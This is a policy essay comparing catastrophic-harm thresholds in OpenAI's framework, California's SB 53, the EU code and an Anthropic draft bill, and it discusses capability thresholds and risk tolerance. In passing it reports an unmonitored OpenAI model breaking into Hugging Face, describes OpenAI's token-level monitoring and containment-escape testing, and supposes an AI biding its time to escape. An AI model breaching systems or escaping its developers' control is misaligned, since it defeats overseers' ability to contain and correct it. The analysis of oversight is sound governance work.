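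OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on its most dangerous models, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, has a much lower threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses much the same definition.

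The table compares these two thresholds with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, and with a federal bill that Anthropic drafted in October 2026.

| Text | Harm that counts | Probability | Irreversibility | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No figure | Part of one test for choosing which dangers to track | Safeguards before release, or during development for the most dangerous abilities |
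| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" | Not in the definition | The company must publish and follow a plan for managing the risk |
| EU code of practice | No figure | Companies set their own criteria | One feature that can make a risk "systemic" | The company must make the risk acceptable before going ahead |
| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion | Foreseeable and imminent | Not in the reported test | A federal judge can suspend the model |

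Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, gave examples of a catastrophe with the same figures as OpenAI's. xAI's 2025 policy set its threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Also in 2025, Google DeepMind and Meta described the harms without figures, and Meta's description included "potentially irreversible" effects on humanity.

### Fifty deaths or thousands

An AI-assisted cyberattack that killed 300 people and did $20 billion in damage would reach six times California's threshold for deaths and 20 times its threshold for damage, but it wouldn't meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

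Some of this gap is reasonable because the two thresholds have different purposes. OpenAI uses its threshold to help decide which abilities call for its most expensive safeguards. California uses its threshold to decide which risks a company has to assess and write about, which costs far less, so the state can reasonably include smaller disasters. The maximum fine per violation is also small, at a thousandth of the damage that makes an incident catastrophic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, and that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

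In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate "Frontier Governance Framework" to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

California's threshold also applies to one incident at a time. If the fictional fleet had 200 serious failures in a year at $10 million each, they would cost $2 billion, but none would count as catastrophic unless many came from the same incident. The law's definition would therefore not cover the kind of slow accumulation that worries Kasirzadeh.

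### Immediate or irreversible

OpenAI tracks a dangerous ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself.

The word "or" in the last test makes a large difference:

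| | People can repair the harm | Nobody can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Passes: a cyberattack shuts down a continent's power for a week | Passes: an engineered virus kills millions |
| Gradual | Fails: bad AI advice slowly lowers a country's savings | Passes: people slowly and permanently lose influence over their governments |

A harm fails OpenAI's test only if it is both gradual and repairable. Excluding such harm is sensible because people can correct it as it happens, much as in Christiano's low-stakes condition. But the test only decides whether OpenAI tracks a danger, and among the dangers that pass, it gives irreversible harm no more weight than immediate, repairable harm.

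The last example in the table passes this test but would probably fail OpenAI's requirement that a harm be measurable, because nobody has a good measure of how much influence people have lost. A company can therefore leave out an irreversible danger because researchers don't yet know how to measure it.

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, also tracked persuasion. The company dropped it in 2025, saying that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this "entirely unpersuasive". He accepts that society must deal with many aspects of persuasion, but points out that OpenAI's old threshold for the worst case described a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief. If a model could do that, people might struggle even to agree that there was harm to repair. OpenAI's 2026 governance document does cover "harmful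 manipulation", a closely related risk, so the company seems to have restored, when writing for regulators, part of what its own criteria had excluded.

### Why companies use capability thresholds

OpenAI's safeguards start when a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability used in place of a direct measure of risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the Astra model reached the "Critical" level for hacking because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

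Testers can find out whether a model can break into well-protected systems by having it try, but they can't test how many deaths it would cause in a year, because that depends on who gets access to it, what those people want and how good everyone else's defences are.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, set out both sides of the choice. They use "risk threshold" for a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, so it is a risk tolerance that people use to make decisions. They give five reasons to have one:

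- It directs companies towards what society cares about, which is harm rather than test scores.
- It helps companies divide their safety spending consistently between different dangers.
- It makes companies more likely to act on their risk estimates.
- It makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along.
- It avoids committing everyone to a particular safety measure too early.

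They also give four reasons for caution. Estimating AI risk is extremely hard. AI has a vast range of uses, good and bad. Companies would have an incentive to produce low estimates. And someone has to make difficult moral choices about how to weigh harm against benefits, the cost of safeguards and uncertainty.

The most serious objection is that risk is hard to estimate, especially the risk of extinction. The moral objection is weaker, because a capability threshold involves the same moral choice. Any company that releases a model has accepted some risk, and leaving the amount unstated makes it harder for others to object. The incentive problem also affects both methods, since a company that wants a low capability score can test its model less thoroughly.

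Koessler and colleagues recommend using both. A company should set a risk threshold, use it to work out capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for its decisions. Here is how that could work, with invented numbers:

1. A regulator decides that AI may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack.
2. Experts estimate that five groups a year attempt such an attack.
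3. A model that raised each group's chance of success by 0.02 percentage points would add about 0.1 points in total, so the capability threshold goes there.
4. A stronger model that raised each group's chance by 1 point would add about 5 points. Its developer would need safeguards that stop 98% of the help.

If 50 groups are trying instead of five, the stronger model adds about 1 point even with its safeguards, which is ten times the limit. No test of the model could reveal that the estimate of five groups was wrong. Someone who knew more about terrorism might notice, but only if the developer had published the estimate along with the capability threshold.

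Capability thresholds are also hard to use in a budget because their results can't be added together. Suppose ten companies each release a model just below the threshold. Each model adds a little risk, but none triggers a response, and nobody can calculate the total risk from ten results of "below threshold".

Regulators in other industries use risk thresholds both to judge whether a risk is acceptable and to decide which safety measures to require. Koessler and colleagues note that British nuclear regulators treat the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. US nuclear regulators use thresholds to work out which safety measures to require, which is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend for AI. They also argue that regulators, rather than companies, are the most legitimate bodies to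 set the limits.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. The agreement let them define those thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors, so a company could keep its promise without giving a probability.

### How the companies' frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI published a comparison of the commitments in 12 companies' frameworks. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who is in charge. For each of the 780 scores, they gave their reasons, quotations from the framework and suggestions for improvement.

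Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Most of the 12 companies could improve a great deal by adopting each other's commitments, since a company with the best existing commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%.

Companies scored especially low on setting a risk tolerance. Meta got 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others were below 10%. No company stated its tolerance as a severity multiplied by a probability. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could measure. OpenAI puts figures on severity, but a reader can't tell whether it would release a model with a 1 in 100 chance of severe harm or insist on 1 in a million.

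Without a written tolerance, a company can lower its standards without anyone noticing. It could accept a 1 in 1,000 risk one year and a 1 in 100 risk the next, and call both "acceptable".

Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. A relative limit can look strict and still let total risk grow. If each new model may add up to 10% to the existing risk, total risk can be 61% higher after five releases, even if every company follows its rule.

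Most companies also scored near zero on looking for dangers nobody has thought of yet, and most described research directions instead of safeguards against losing control of an AI. Both weaknesses matter especially for irreversible failures.

These scores measure what the companies wrote, not how careful they are in practice. The scoring also involves judgement, and the criteria follow an earlier proposal co-written by Siméon Campos, one of the same researchers. Some companies have changed their policies since. But strict marking probably doesn't explain a low score on risk tolerance, because a company can state a probability and a severity in one sentence, and none had done so.

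Ziosi and colleagues sort the unsolved problems in AI risk management into those where experts disagree about the science, those where AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but haven't done it. The missing risk tolerances seem to involve all three. Nobody can estimate the probabilities well. Established risk management sets the criteria for acceptable risk before analysing the dangers, while many AI companies start from capabilities. And a company that can't estimate a probability could still say what level of risk it would accept.

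Some useful criteria don't need a probability. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a safety goal that "no single failure shall cause loss of life", which resembles the FAA's rule for aircraft. An AI company could promise that no single failure will leave a dangerous model running where nobody can switch it off. Engineers could check much of that by looking at how the safeguards depend on one another.

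### Has OpenAI rewritten its framework?

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) gives two reasons: Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring that model because it had underestimated its capabilities. Any system that uses capability thresholds to decide when safeguards start has this weakness, since a company that misjudges a model's capabilities may not have safeguards in place when it needs them.

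OpenAI's new monitoring checks every token a model processes and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing cost, and OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. Thirty minutes is far faster than the nine days OpenAI took to identify its own agents in July. The fictional fleet would still take about 570,000 actions in 30 minutes, so the monitoring could help contain a spreading fault but couldn't stop a single irreversible action.

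OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten framework by the end of November 2026. It rated Astra Critical under the existing framework on 1 September, and CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that GPT-6 Cyber received the same rating on 5 November. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, said the company was still working on a framework for its new safety practices.

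OpenAI's practices have changed more than its published thresholds. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that a model now needs a safety review before each new stage, and that it believes frontier models should train without live access to the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its containment. These measures are well suited to irreversible failures because they work before any harm occurs, but they don't specify how much risk OpenAI would accept.

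In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the resulting standard "super vague" and criticizes it for leaving unclear how much assurance would be enough. Even a rough figure, such as a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of severe harm, would give the people reviewing a model something to compare their estimates with.

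People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a later, different plan by OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, to set shared limits for the whole industry. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. One measure of capability would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. OpenAI considers it the closest approximation it has to a model's IQ.

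A general measure like this could trigger safeguards before anyone has identified a particular danger, which would help with the unknown risks that most frameworks neglect. But it is an even weaker guide to likely harm than a hacking test, because harm also depends on which systems a model can reach.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill among US lawmakers, after Politico obtained a copy. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the bill would allow the government to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

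Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes a bill that would let the government halt a model only if the danger came from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the AI companies could pay, would report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to stop the model, and no other agency could act on its own.

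The harm threshold is low, but the word "imminent" makes the test much harder to meet. Suppose experts believe that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction over the next ten years. That is 8 million expected deaths, 160,000 times the threshold of 50, but a judge might well decide that the harm is not imminent. The same judge could suspend a model about to cause a $2 billion cyberattack, from which everyone would recover. If an AI were waiting for a better chance to escape, the risk might not look imminent until it was too late to go to court.

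Speed is also a problem. Seventy-two hours is about as long as the whole attack on Hugging Face lasted, and the judge would need more time to decide. The delay matters less if evaluators find the danger before a model is released, which is when the bill would be most useful.

There are good reasons to limit the government's power. An official might shut down a safe model for political reasons, which would hurt the hospitals or businesses that relied on it. Anthropic had recently faced sudden restrictions when US export controls led to a halt in access to two of its models in June 2026, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports. But a company that drafts the rules for its own industry also has an interest in making them hard to apply. Anthropic's own proposal in June was broader. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the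 power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes a proposal to let governments block models with a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", without requiring the harm to be imminent.

Anthropic's draft competed with other proposals. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce their own AI safety bill within days. In the House, the FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, and most Democrats opposed weakening the safeguards that California, Illinois and New York had enacted.

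At the end of November, Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, described AI legislation in Congress as largely stalled, with Democrats due to take control of both chambers in January. *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (Gupta) reports that a 30 November essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments before training, government-approved tests that could block unsafe models, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build its successor. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, which is close to the opposite of the October draft.

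The waiting period is the part most relevant to irreversible failures because it would give people two or three months to discover a flaw before the model could pass it on to its successor.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the new proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some critics wanted to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Such a ban needs no risk tolerance, but someone would still have to decide which systems are too powerful.

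Amodei wrote that people can never reduce the risks to "precisely zero" but can make them "very small". He gave no figure in that passage.

### Harm above the threshold

None of the four texts in the first table sets a separate limit for irreversible harm. OpenAI's framework and the EU code come closest. Both use irreversibility to help decide which risks deserve attention, but they then put recoverable and unrecoverable disasters in the same class.

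Under California's definition, the class includes everything from 51 deaths to 8 billion. OpenAI rates a model High if it makes existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical, the level above, if it opens up new ones. A model that enabled a new kind of cyberattack costing $300 billion could therefore be rated Critical even if everyone recovered within a year, while a model that made a known route to an unrecoverable pandemic easier could be rated High.

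A company doesn't always need to know how severe an attack would be to prevent it. A safeguard that stops a model from helping anyone make a biological weapon prevents an attack that would kill 1,000 people as well as one that would kill a billion.

The distinction between recoverable and unrecoverable failures matters more when some risk remains after safeguards and a company must decide whether to proceed. For the $300 billion cyberattack, the company could reasonably consider insurance, backups and how quickly its customers could recover. None of these help with an unrecoverable failure, so the company shouldn't be able to use them to justify that risk. Putting both failures in a single "severe harm" class lets it make the same argument for both.

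Lawmakers could fix this without estimating any probabilities. They could keep SB 53's present threshold for disclosure and add a second one for harm that no named party could repair within, say, 50 years. A developer whose model might plausibly cause such harm would then need outside approval before training or release, even if the danger was not imminent. People would still argue about which models met the second threshold, but they would have to do so before the models were running.
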